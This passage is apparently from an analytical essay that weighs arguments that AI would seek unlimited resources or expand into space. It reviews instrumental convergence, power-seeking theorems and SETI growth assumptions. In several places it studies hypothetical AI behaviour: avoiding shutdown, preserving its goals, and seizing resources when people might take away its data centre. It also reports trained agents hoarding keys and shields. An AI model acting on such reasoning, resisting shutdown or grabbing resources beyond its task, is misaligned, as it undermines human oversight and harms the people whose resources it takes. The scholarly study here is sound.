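They illustrate this with a toy world in which every region is a row of cells, each set to 0, 1 or X. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip a cell. The agent changes a region whether or not it cares about what happens there. If it is indifferent to the region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns every cell there except perhaps one. If it does care about the region, it sets as many cells to 1 as its energy allows and burns what it can't use.

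Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not difficult, and that the intuitions hold only insofar as such simple models apply to reality. Their agent knows the consequences of everything it does and is not part of the world it acts on. It encounters other agents only as features of a region whose behaviour it can already predict. The result follows largely from the definition of a "cheap lunch". Once a region offers useful resources that at least replace those spent obtaining them, it would be surprising if a perfect maximiser left them there. Whether real places offer such lunches to real AI systems is an empirical question.

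The regions in the model could be planets, countries or rooms, so it does not require a cosmic setting. Space travel appears only as an example of a constraint that could be added, which would bar the agent from distant regions until it had used the necessary resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares bring up the cosmos when they answer Tipler, who had argued in 1980 that self-copying probes could fill the Galaxy. By 2015 he was making a related argument about AI, that powerful agents will leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an indifferent agent will take the resources in space and strip the Earth as well, unless stripping the Earth takes more resources than it yields. They estimate that each square metre of land yields around 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, plus about 10^8 joules stored in living things.

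This answers Tipler if the AI is completely indifferent to people. But on those figures, the biomass is worth only ten days of sunlight, and the sunlight falling on the Earth's land is about one part in 20 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that could surround the Sun would lose very little by sparing the Earth, so by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, a very slight preference for leaving people alone could protect them. It would have to be the right preference, since the agent in the toy world rearranges the regions it cares about. The AI would also start out on Earth, where it might want the nearest resources first. Even so, abundant resources in space make expansion more attractive while reducing what the AI would lose by leaving the Earth alone.

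### Taking the stars out

With the argument set out in full, one can sort its premises by where they come from.

| Premise | Where it comes from | Needs the cosmos? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acts roughly like an expected-utility maximiser | Decision theory | No |
| Its final goal could be almost anything, including one that gives people no weight | Theory of motivation | No |
| More resources would help with most such goals | Decision theory, plus facts about the tasks | No |
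| Resources within reach cost less to take than they are worth | Facts about technology and power | No |
| Matter and starlight can become almost anything useful, such as computronium | Astroengineering | Yes |
| One cheap probe opens up most of the rest | Astroengineering | Yes |
| Nobody else already holds the stars | SETI and the Fermi paradox | Yes |

Much of the argument holds without its last three premises. An AI that wants more computing power for some purpose of its own still has a reason to take money, electricity, data centres and land, and to stop people from interfering. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's warning requires nothing more. An AI strong enough to take everything people depend on would be just as disastrous for them whether or not it later went on to Mercury. Finding Dyson spheres absurd is therefore not, by itself, a reason to dismiss the danger.

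Without the cosmos, the argument no longer supports the word "unlimited", and it loses much of its force for AIs that don't want very much. On Earth nearly everything useful has an owner who will object, and each further unit of power or land tends to cost more than the last. A rented data centre might be enough for an AI with a small task. Bostrom similarly says that agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources, or that compete with others of similar strength, may often find it not worth investing in more. He also says that strategic considerations among several superintelligences complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

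So the paperclip maker and the pi calculator would seek all of Earth's resources with or without the probes. Bostrom needs the probes to explain why an AI whose goals concern only its home planet would also expand into space. Such an AI has little use for another star, but it would go after one because doing so takes almost no resources. The astronomers' contribution therefore matters most for the agents that seem least likely to expand, and two of Bostrom's notes try to extend the argument to agents of this kind.

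### The AI that wants 32 paperclips

In one note, Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that there are 32 or that they all meet the specification, so it can raise its expected utility by checking repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but Bostrom argues that the AI will keep checking, and keep acquiring resources to check with, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

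Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's utility is 1 if it has succeeded and 0 if it has failed. After the first count, it estimates a one-in-a-million chance that it made a mistake, and each further test removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first test then adds 9×10^-7 to its expected utility, and the next adds 9×10^-8. The gains shrink tenfold each time but never reach zero, so if testing has no downside, the AI never stops testing.

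Suppose instead that each test sets the AI back by the equivalent of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. The third test adds 9×10^-9, which outweighs that loss. The fourth would add only 9×10^-10, so the AI stops after three. Bostrom does include this condition, writing that the AI could go on without limit "if there were no relevant cost". But the condition is very hard to meet, because an AI that acts for a one-in-a-billion gain should be just as sensitive to a one-in-a-billion loss. Large-scale resource gathering could alarm people into shutting the AI down, or produce a faulty copy that melts the paperclips.

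The AI also seems to have little use for a galaxy, since it could count 32 paperclips with a few good instruments. After a few thousand tests, its remaining doubts will be of another kind, such as whether its memory is corrupt or its world is a simulation, and more stars might not help to resolve them. The AI would have a better reason to expand if its goal were to keep 32 paperclips in existence, because then anyone who might destroy one would be a threat. But it would be expanding for defence, and would have to weigh the threats it removed against those it created.

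### The AI that discounts the future

In the other note, Bostrom argues that impatience would not give an AI a reason to stop expanding. Suppose the AI values resources less the later it gets them, by a fixed percentage a year. This discounting is exponential, while the speed of light keeps the AI's holdings from growing exponentially, so the present value of further expansion eventually becomes tiny. But seen from today, the resources needed to launch a probe in 100 million years are also worth almost nothing, because they are discounted by the same factor as the benefit.

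He adds in brackets that this holds up to a constant factor. He doesn't work the factor out, but it is easy to do. Let r be the yearly discount rate, C the cost of a probe launched t years from now, and B the benefit, which arrives τ years after the launch. The value of the launch, seen from today, is

[B / (1 + r)^τ − C] / (1 + r)^t

Bostrom is right that the launch date t can't turn a gain into a loss, because it only scales the whole expression. But the delay τ discounts the benefit B and not the cost C, so the probe is worth launching only if B/C is greater than (1 + r)^τ.

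| Delay between cost and benefit (τ) | Share of the benefit left at 1% a year | Share left at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100 years | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00005 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 years | 6×10^-44 | 0.00005 |

At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a delay of ten years hardly matters, but a delay of 1,000 years requires a return of about 21,000 times the investment. A self-copying probe that captures a star could well return that much, because it takes so few resources to build. But the required ratio grows exponentially with the delay. Even a return of 10^20 times the investment would not justify waiting more than about 4,600 years, and a direct flight to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would take millions of years.

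An impatient AI could still spread a long way in short hops. The flight from one settled star to the next would take perhaps a few decades, and if the AI can use the new star's resources there, τ stays small however far the frontier has moved. Bostrom's reply then works, and the AI keeps expanding. This fits an AI that values paperclips regardless of where they are.

It doesn't apply to the AI that cares only about its home planet, which benefits from a distant star only when something useful gets back, such as the result of a calculation. Nothing can travel faster than light, so a star 1,000 light-years away has a τ of at least 1,000 years, even if the probe that captures it sets out from a neighboring star. At a discount rate of 1 percent, this AI would stop expanding within about 4,600 light-years of home, well short of filling the Galaxy, even if every probe eventually returned 10^20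 times the resources it used. With no discounting, the limit disappears, so how far such an AI would go depends on its discount rate. Bostrom concedes part of this in another note, where he lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence might not develop a technology.

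## Would most AI goals lead to unlimited expansion?

Checking Bostrom's claim that resources would help with most goals requires a way to count goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have reached different answers, partly because they count goals in different ways.

### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. The draw gives each possible history of the world a score, which is higher the better that history satisfies Sia. To avoid favouring any goal, Gallow assumes that every history's score has the same average across draws and is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. He also assumes that the scores of different histories are independent of each other. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

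Gallow counts a means as convergent if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. This is a weak requirement, since an act Sia would choose 11 percent of the time from ten options would meet it.

Gallow proves that, between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But when there are three or more acts to choose from, Sia is more likely to choose some than others, and he finds three such biases.

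One is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain outcome is worth whatever that one world is worth to Sia, which may be a great deal or very little. An act that could lead to many different worlds is worth their average, which will usually be middling. If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in how much Sia might value an act A is proportional to

√( Σ P_A(W)² )

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia chooses A. This comes to 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. A wider spread gives an act a better chance of being the best on the menu (and also the worst). The effect can be small: in Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

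Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will certainly lead it to choose a. There are three possible results: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If how much Sia likes each result is drawn independently from the same distribution, changing its desires is best only a third of the time.

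The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. If Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one, there is a 90 percent chance that its favourite comes after the first day, so it will probably turn down the first one.

Gathering resources is not on the list. Gallow sees no reason to think that it generally leaves less to chance, and having more choices is not the same as having more things, or even as staying alive. In one of his examples, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If Sia's desires are random, it is more likely to prefer roulette, because roulette can lead to further choices. Another of his examples is an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this AI because it would delay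 the delivery.

### The missing action

When Gallow posted a draft of the paper, titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, on the Alignment Forum, a commenter objected that none of his models contains an action like gathering resources, which puts an agent in a better position to act later. The commenter proposed an alternative in which the state of the world is a list of 1,000 numbers that an agent can edit over a million steps. The agent can start making small edits at once, or first improve its technology and then make larger ones. The commenter thought that for the vast majority of random goals, the agent would do better to improve its technology first.

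Gallow replied that his results cover every decision, including this one. For any two complete plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. He said he had no idea whether Sia would tend to seek power in the commenter's world, because two of his biases conflict. Plans that start by gaining power are more numerous, but their results are less predictable. (The same conflict would arise over sending probes to other galaxies.)

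The commenter answered that comparing two particular plans is the wrong test. The best plan of all could nearly always begin with better technology, even if a given plan that begins that way is no more likely to win than one that doesn't.

This is logically correct, but whether it happens depends on how the random goals are drawn. Suppose an agent controls a dial. Small edits can set it to −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, and better technology would let the agent set it to −10, −5, 5 or 10 instead. If the agent's liking for each setting is an independent draw, as in Gallow's model, its favourite is equally likely to be in either group, so better technology gives it no advantage. Now suppose it likes similar settings about equally, because it wants the dial either as high or as low as possible. Its favourite is then always 10 or −10, so it always needs the better technology.

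Gallow's negative result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that how much Sia likes one world is no evidence of how much it likes similar worlds. Other commenters reasonably found this implausible, since an AI that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one.

But dropping the assumption doesn't by itself show that AIs will want resources. An agent might want the dial at 0.5 and like other settings less the farther they are from it. This agent also likes similar settings about equally, but it has no use for better technology. More resources help when an agent can't yet reach its best outcome, and some goals don't meet that condition.

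### Counting reward functions

An earlier attempt to count goals comes from computer science. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, with values near 1 describing a patient agent. They define the power of a state s as

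POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3. By the same reasoning, a free choice among n states gives n/(n + 1), so 99 states give 0.99, and all the states in the universe could add no more than another 0.01. Having some options matters a great deal on this measure, but having unlimited options matters very little. (The result would be different if a few rare states offered enormous rewards.)

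Turner and colleagues avoid depending on one distribution of goals by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states. They say "most" goals favour an action if at least as many of these shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter a room where it can settle in either of two states, and the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so entering the room is better in the other four. If the room had 1,000 states, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

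Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for environments with certain symmetries. They conclude that agents maximising their long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score. Patience matters because an agent whose discount factor γ is 0 moves to the next state with the highest reward and ignores its later options.

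They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents gather resources, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others. They also note that an optimal agent will tend not to break a vase right away, because that would reduce its options. Taking a planet apart is also hard to undo, so an agent that wanted to keep its options open might leave Mercury alone until it was sure what to build.

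The theorems assumed agents that always act optimally, which real systems don't. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli showed that the procedure that selects an agent's actions need only be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can steer it towards different outcomes.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued without limit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if resources would help with most goals, much more would have to be true for catastrophe to follow. Agents may find power useful without pursuing it, and they may pursue it without permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate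 its rivals, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

A prediction of unlimited expansion has to clear the same hurdle. An AI could seek resources and stop at a second data centre.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where an agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Then either engineers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much alike and not care how many there are.

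The second answer is more believable, but anyone who gives it can no longer rely on counting states elsewhere. A galaxy's matter can be arranged in an immense number of ways, but that number is relevant only to an agent that cares about the differences between the arrangements.

Another problem with shuffling rewards is that the shuffled versions of an AI's goal may not be goals its training could easily have produced. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, also conclude that what matters is which goals future systems will actually have. Human intentions, technical limits and training will all constrain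 those goals. They note that this counts against Gallow's negative results too, since those also assume random desires.

Turner and colleagues accept that designers will try to specify good rewards, but argue that rewards that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking may be hard to find. Drawing goals at random may be a fair way to express ignorance about what an AI's goals will be, but it is a poor way to forecast them if training reliably pushes them in one direction.

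Two other papers question assumptions behind the counting arguments. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He examines accounts based on probability and on fit, and concludes that accepting either one undermines the argument's frightening conclusions.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it does have. Crossing the Galaxy takes a very long time, and on this view an AI that lost interest in paperclips halfway across would not be irrational. But while it still wanted paperclips, it could foresee the change and have a reason to prevent it, which is how Gallow's bias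 towards preserving desires arises.

### Easy to please and hard to please

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is the most careful recent defence of convergence, though a partial one. Tarsney also gives his agents random goals, but he doesn't assume that how much they value one outcome is independent of how much they value another. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, an agent with any preferences at all will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

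Money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's abilities in this way. Tarsney calls this connection "a bit more tenuous" than the ones he draws for survival and information, because it relies on the idealisation that resources are useful for any end. Most real choices also open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

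He shows this with an example of ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the rest at about 8 percent each. Suppose an agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. Ruling out the tenth gives it an expected value of 1, while boosting one of the good outcomes gives it only 0.92. An agent that is hard to please values a single outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it does better by boosting that outcome, for an expected value of 0.25, than by ruling out another, for 0.11.

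Two perfectly rational AIs can want different kinds of power. One that is easy to please mainly wants protection against a few bad outcomes, which might take little more than a secure home, while one that is hard to please has more reason to gamble on something grand. We can't tell from the instrumental convergence thesis which kind developers will build.

Tarsney thinks his results are most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this tempting, unless the attempt required a great sacrifice or they already expected to do very well without it. In a world like the present one, where nobody can get anything like absolute power and trying is dangerous, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do. Bostrom's picture, in which the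 stars are unclaimed and probes take few resources to build, is much closer to the first situation, so anyone who relies on it has to argue that an AI starting on Earth could reach that situation.

### How the goal changes the appetite

A small example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the shape of the goal. An AI has one unit of resources, say a data centre. It can keep this for certain or try to seize 1,000 units. If it fails, people switch it off and it has nothing. Let u(R) be the value it places on having R units, with u(0) = 0. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than

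u(1) / u(1,000)

The same calculation works for a prize of a billion units, a crude stand-in for what space might add.

| The AI's goal | Chance of success needed for 1,000 units | Chance needed for a billion units |
|---|---|---|
| Insatiable: every unit is worth the same | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Risk-averse: each doubling adds about the same value | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 |
| Bounded: one unit gets it halfway to the best possible result | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
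| Satiable: it can use only one unit | never worth trying | never worth trying |
| Impatient: like the insatiable AI, but discounting by 10% a year | never worth trying | never worth trying |
| Local: like the insatiable AI, but only five units are near enough to use | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |

The risk-averse row uses u(R) = log2(1 + R), and the bounded row uses u(R) = R/(1 + R). The impatient AI has to wait 100 years for the 1,000 units, which makes them worth only 0.07 of a unit today, and 1,000 years for the billion, which makes them worth practically nothing.

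If the prize becomes a million times larger, the insatiable AI will accept odds a million times worse, the risk-averse AI will accept odds about three times worse, and the others won't accept worse odds at all. Anyone who argues that the size of the cosmos makes AI more dangerous is therefore assuming that the AI has a goal near the top of the table.

The lower rows do not guarantee restraint, however. Like the AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, the risk-averse and bounded AIs would stop only if continuing had some drawback or risk.

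An AI may also seek resources for protection. Suppose the satiable AI thinks there is a 50% chance that people will take away its one data centre. Staying put is then worth only half as much to it, and if 1,000 units would make it secure, it should try to seize them whenever it has a better than even chance of success. Aversion to risk doesn't prevent this, since staying put is now risky too. If people could credibly promise to leave its data centre alone, this AI would lose its reason to attack, but the insatiable AI would still want the other 999 units.

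### What training has produced so far

The table doesn't show which of these goals real systems will have. Experiments with simple trained agents give some clues, and in at least two cases an agent hoarded things it did not need. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. Bales and colleagues report that it kept collecting shields in places with no monsters, where doing so wasted effort.

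Both agents hoarded keys or shields because training had rewarded behaviour that involved collecting them, and the habit carried over to places where it no longer helped. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted a different kind of hoarding, in which an agent works out that resources would serve some further goal. Neither agent needed to do that, so an AI could become acquisitive even if Gallow is right that rationality doesn't favour gathering resources. But what it hoarded would depend on its training, and an agent that collects virtual keys wouldn't necessarily try to acquire stars.

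Thorstad argues that language models are less likely to make such mistakes, because they have learned from text covering nearly all areas of human knowledge and understand what people mean. He borrowed a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with only that aim. It listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

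The exchange is good evidence that the model doesn't interpret instructions as literally as Russell's machine does, but weak evidence of how a model would act. Thorstad asked one model about an imaginary situation, and it had nothing to gain by answering differently. He also didn't ask how many resources it would try to acquire. A system that refused to harm patients could still try to acquire every data centre on Earth for cancer research.

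To measure a system's appetite for resources, an experimenter would have to vary the amount available. The experimenter could give an AI agent a task that needs a known amount of computing power, let it take more, and change the price of the extra power and the risk of getting caught. If the agent kept taking more than it could use when the extra was free but stopped when there was a small charge, its appetite would be weak. If it accepted worse odds as the amount available grew, it would look more like the insatiable AI. The test could also show whether the system behaves as if it had a stable goal, which most of the theory assumes.

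The results would not extend to the stars, though. Compare an AI that values every unit equally with one whose appetite levels off at around a million units, so that

u(R) = R / (1 + R / 1,000,000)

With 1,000 units on offer, the two AIs' valuations differ by only a tenth of a percent, which an experiment on a real system probably couldn't detect. With a billion units on offer, the insatiable AI values them 1,000 times as highly as the other does. In 1971, Kaplan warned Kardashev's readers not to project a trend much beyond the range of the data, and the same caution applies to predicting how an AI would value large amounts of resources from how it values small ones.

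Modest behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret, because no test offers anything like absolute power. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive when an agent could gain such power. Greedy behaviour would be easier to act on, since a system that took far more computing power than its task required would already be a problem on Earth.

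## Do these measures project the values of industrial society?

Kaplan objected to long extrapolations on methodological grounds. Later critics have asked why endless growth seemed natural in the first place, and they answer that SETI writers mistook the habits of their own society for a law of nature. Some study the history of energy use, some draw on anthropology, and some write about the beliefs of people who build AI. Even if they are right about Kardashev and Dyson, it doesn't follow that they are right about AI, because the main argument for resource-seeking AI is that an AI would seek resources as a means to its goals, which doesn't rely on industrial history.

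### A boom taken for a law

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, suggest that the belief in unbounded exponential growth may reflect an "anthropocentric bias". The belief took hold during the rapid growth that began in the 1950s, which researchers now call the Great Acceleration. They cite Sebastian von Hoerner, who in 1975 assumed 7 percent annual growth because data at the time supported it. Growth in energy use has since slowed to around 2 percent. Over a century, energy use would increase about 870-fold at 7 percent a year and about 7-fold at 2 percent.

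The example shows how quickly a growth rate can go out of date, but it's hard to accuse von Hoerner of believing in endless growth. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) lists the same 1975 paper among the critiques of that idea. The charge doesn't fit Kardashev neatly either. In 1964, in the middle of the boom, he assumed growth of only 1 percent. But he may have absorbed his era's confidence that growth would continue, since he saw "no reasons why the tempo of increase in energy consumption should fall" by much.

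The idea of filling the sky is older than the post-war boom. Palladium traces visions of a fully artificial planet to the 1700s and of a fully artificial universe to the early 1900s. Malthus published his theory of population in 1798, and Stapledon described his ringed stars in 1937. The boom may still explain why astronomers found steady exponential growth plausible. Kardashev lived under a planned economy and Dyson in a market one, so if both were projecting their society's values, those were the values of industrial society generally and not just of capitalism.

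Some researchers still use the scale to make forecasts. Vidal and colleagues extend the growth rate since 1975 and find that humanity would reach Type I around the year 2500. That would require growth of about 1.3 percent a year for almost five centuries, a projection based on only five decades of data. They call projections to Type II and beyond more speculative.

### Ten futures for the Earth

Haqq-Misra and colleagues tried to replace the single growth curve with a systematic set of alternatives. They described the world 1,000 years from now by eight features. Three concern society: whether resources are scarce, how many people rule, and whether social life is hierarchical. The other five concern technology, including how much it overlaps with the living world and where in the solar system most of it is. Choosing one value for each feature gives 5,760 combinations.

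The researchers then scored pairs of values for consistency and dropped combinations with a bad match. Rule by one person, for example, doesn't fit a society that distributes power evenly. They matched the remaining social options with the technological ones and grouped similar results, which left ten scenarios. For each scenario, they worked out how its inhabitants would meet needs such as subsistence and protection, how many inhabitants there would be, and what technology this would require. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted descriptions and arguments about consistency, which the researchers checked and corrected.

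| Scenario | Energy use (today = 1) | Where its technology reaches | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 0.05 | Earth | none |
| Restoration | 0.5 | Earth | none |
| Golden Age | 1.3 | Venus to Neptune | none |
| Ouroboros | 3 (before a collapse) | Earth to the Moon | growth and collapse |
| Big Brother is Watching | 3 | Venus to Neptune | 0.12% |
| Out of Eden | 3 | Mercury to the edge of the solar system | none |
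| Transhumanism | 5 | Venus to the Kuiper belt | none |
| Wild West | 13 | Earth to the asteroid belt | 0.26% |
| Sword of Damocles | 33 | Venus to the Kuiper belt | 0.35% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 17,000 | Mercury to the edge of the solar system | 0.98% |

Five of the ten scenarios have stopped growing, and a sixth alternates between growth and collapse. Of the four that still grow, only Deus Ex Machina comes close to Kardashev's 1 percent growth rate. It is also the only one to pass Type I as Sagan defined it. In that scenario, a sentient AI leaves Earth to humans and builds megastructures across the rest of the solar system.

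This count supports only limited conclusions. Haqq-Misra and colleagues decline to say how probable any scenario is, and they warn that a feature's frequency among the ten does not indicate its frequency in reality. The growth rates also depend on the simplifying assumption that new demands and better efficiency cancel out, so that each inhabitant in every scenario uses 75 gigajoules a year, about today's world average. Energy use can therefore grow only if the population does. To match 1 percent growth for 1,000 years, a scenario would need about 170 trillion inhabitants, so nine of the ten unsurprisingly fall short.

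The exercise shows that there is no obvious contradiction in the idea of a technological society that stops growing. That is a fair answer to Kardashev's remark that he saw no reason for growth to slow, but it doesn't show that growth is unlikely.

AI drives the one fast-growing future, but this is weak evidence that AI would expand. Haqq-Misra and colleagues derived technology from human needs, which don't explain why an AI would want to leave Earth and build megastructures, so the motive had to come from the story. The features they had chosen for this scenario already spread technology across space, and a language model wrote the first draft. That model may well have been trained on the same science fiction that popularized Dyson's sphere. The scenario's energy figures are also odd, because the AI civilization uses about a billionth of the Sun's output although its Dyson sphere elements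 are supposed to capture a large fraction of it.

### A ceiling instead of a forecast

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis separate two assumptions that people who use the Kardashev scale often treat as one: that a civilization will use more energy, and that it will spread through more space. In Golden Age, one of the ten scenarios, civilization reaches from Venus to Neptune on only a third more energy than humanity uses now. Hanson's fastest colonists also spread without using much energy. An AI could multiply its electricity use without leaving the continent it started on, so an argument that AI will want more energy doesn't show that it will go into space.

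The three researchers propose reading the scale as a "luminosity limit", the most starlight that anyone could collect within a given region. They estimate it by drawing a line from Type I to Type IV, a later addition to the scale for a civilization that uses the energy of the whole observable universe:

E = 10^13.4 × R^1.5

Here E is the maximum energy in joules per year and R is the radius of the region in metres. A region with ten times the radius has a limit about 32 times as high. All ten scenarios fall below the line.

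The formula is very rough. For Type II, it uses a region that extends about 230 times as far from the Sun as the Earth does. Dyson's builders could get all their material from no farther away than Jupiter, yet their sphere would collect about 700 times as much energy as the formula allows for a region of that size. But the idea of a limit doesn't depend on this formula, since nobody can collect more starlight than stars emit. *A qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (Ivanov et al., 2020) also describes Kardashev's figures as upper limits.

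This reply defends the scale by dropping the claim that critics objected to. A ceiling is the most that is available, and it doesn't imply how fast anyone will approach it or whether they will try. Bostrom's cosmic endowment is a ceiling in the same sense.

### Ladders and colonies

*The Grass of the Universe* (Likavčan 2024) develops a criticism that Haqq-Misra and Baum made in 2009 along with their sustainability solution to the Fermi paradox. They argued that people expect aliens to expand because people think of human history as a series of civilizations that colonize more and more territory. That picture describes neither the long run of human history nor the full range of human societies. Likavčan avoids even the word "civilization" when writing about aliens because of its colonial connotations.

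The historian George Basalla similarly argued in *Civilized Life in the Universe* (2006) that scientists tend to model aliens on their own society. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning has criticized SETI writers for relying on old theories that all societies climb through the same stages. Another anthropologist, William Lempert, has examined the colonial assumptions in stories about contact. Rebecca Charbonneau has written a history of how the Cold War shaped SETI on both sides of the Iron Curtain.

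Objections to words like "colonize" don't affect the forecasts, since a probe needs as much energy to "settle" a star as to "colonize" it. The objection about evidence is more serious, because anyone who cites human history to show that intelligent beings expand also has to count the societies that stayed where they were. Hart's point that one expanding civilization could fill the Galaxy doesn't answer this objection when the question is whether a particular AI would expand.

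Kardashev generalized from industrial growth on Earth, but Likavčan's alternative has a similar weakness. He reasons that if exponential growth is unsustainable everywhere, any viable alien community will tend towards a shrinking or steady economy. But much of his evidence that such growth is unsustainable comes from ecological economics and concerns environmental harm on Earth alone.

Ranking civilizations by power also ignores how they use it. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) notes that a civilization that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that uses the same power for sophisticated computing. Sagan also proposed ranking civilizations by stored information, and the cosmologist John Barrow proposed ranking them by how small an object they can manipulate. A society could rise on Barrow's scale without getting any bigger. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) mentions both alternatives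 but finds no obvious better replacement for Kardashev's crude levels.

Ivanov and colleagues proposed a scale based on how a species relates to its environment. Animals mostly use the environment as it is, and humans modify it. A more advanced species would modify itself to fit the environment, and the most advanced would merge with it. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that advanced aliens could live in the Galaxy without our noticing, since a species that adapts itself may not need much energy.

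Ivanov and colleagues rejected energy as the sole measure of progress, but their scale still assumes that advanced civilizations expand. In its highest class, a civilization turns the dead matter of the universe into thinking matter, which they call a natural consequence if "the ultimate goal of intelligence is to spread".

### Everything needs energy

Defenders of Kardashev's scale can reply that the need for energy isn't peculiar to industrial societies. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis point out that cells, plants, cities and machines all need free energy (energy that can still do work) and can use it for a vast range of purposes. Astronomers who know nothing about an alien culture therefore have a good reason to look for its energy use. But needing energy doesn't give us reason to expect energy use to keep rising, just as every animal needs food but most adult animals don't eat more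 each year.

The same three researchers describe two different effects AI could have on energy use. They suggest that general AI might make a society so efficient that it no longer needs an exponentially growing energy supply. Later they imagine a future in which the exponentially growing energy demands of computing gradually heat the Earth. Both scenarios are compatible with the fact that computers need energy.

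Some physicists make a stronger claim, that nature favours whatever uses up available energy fastest. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, tested this idea by applying a high voltage to vials of silver particles suspended in alcohol. The particles linked up into chains that conducted electricity and gave off heat. When the researchers connected two vials in parallel, usually only one developed a lasting chain. Once a chain conducts well, the voltage across both vials falls too low to build a chain in the other.

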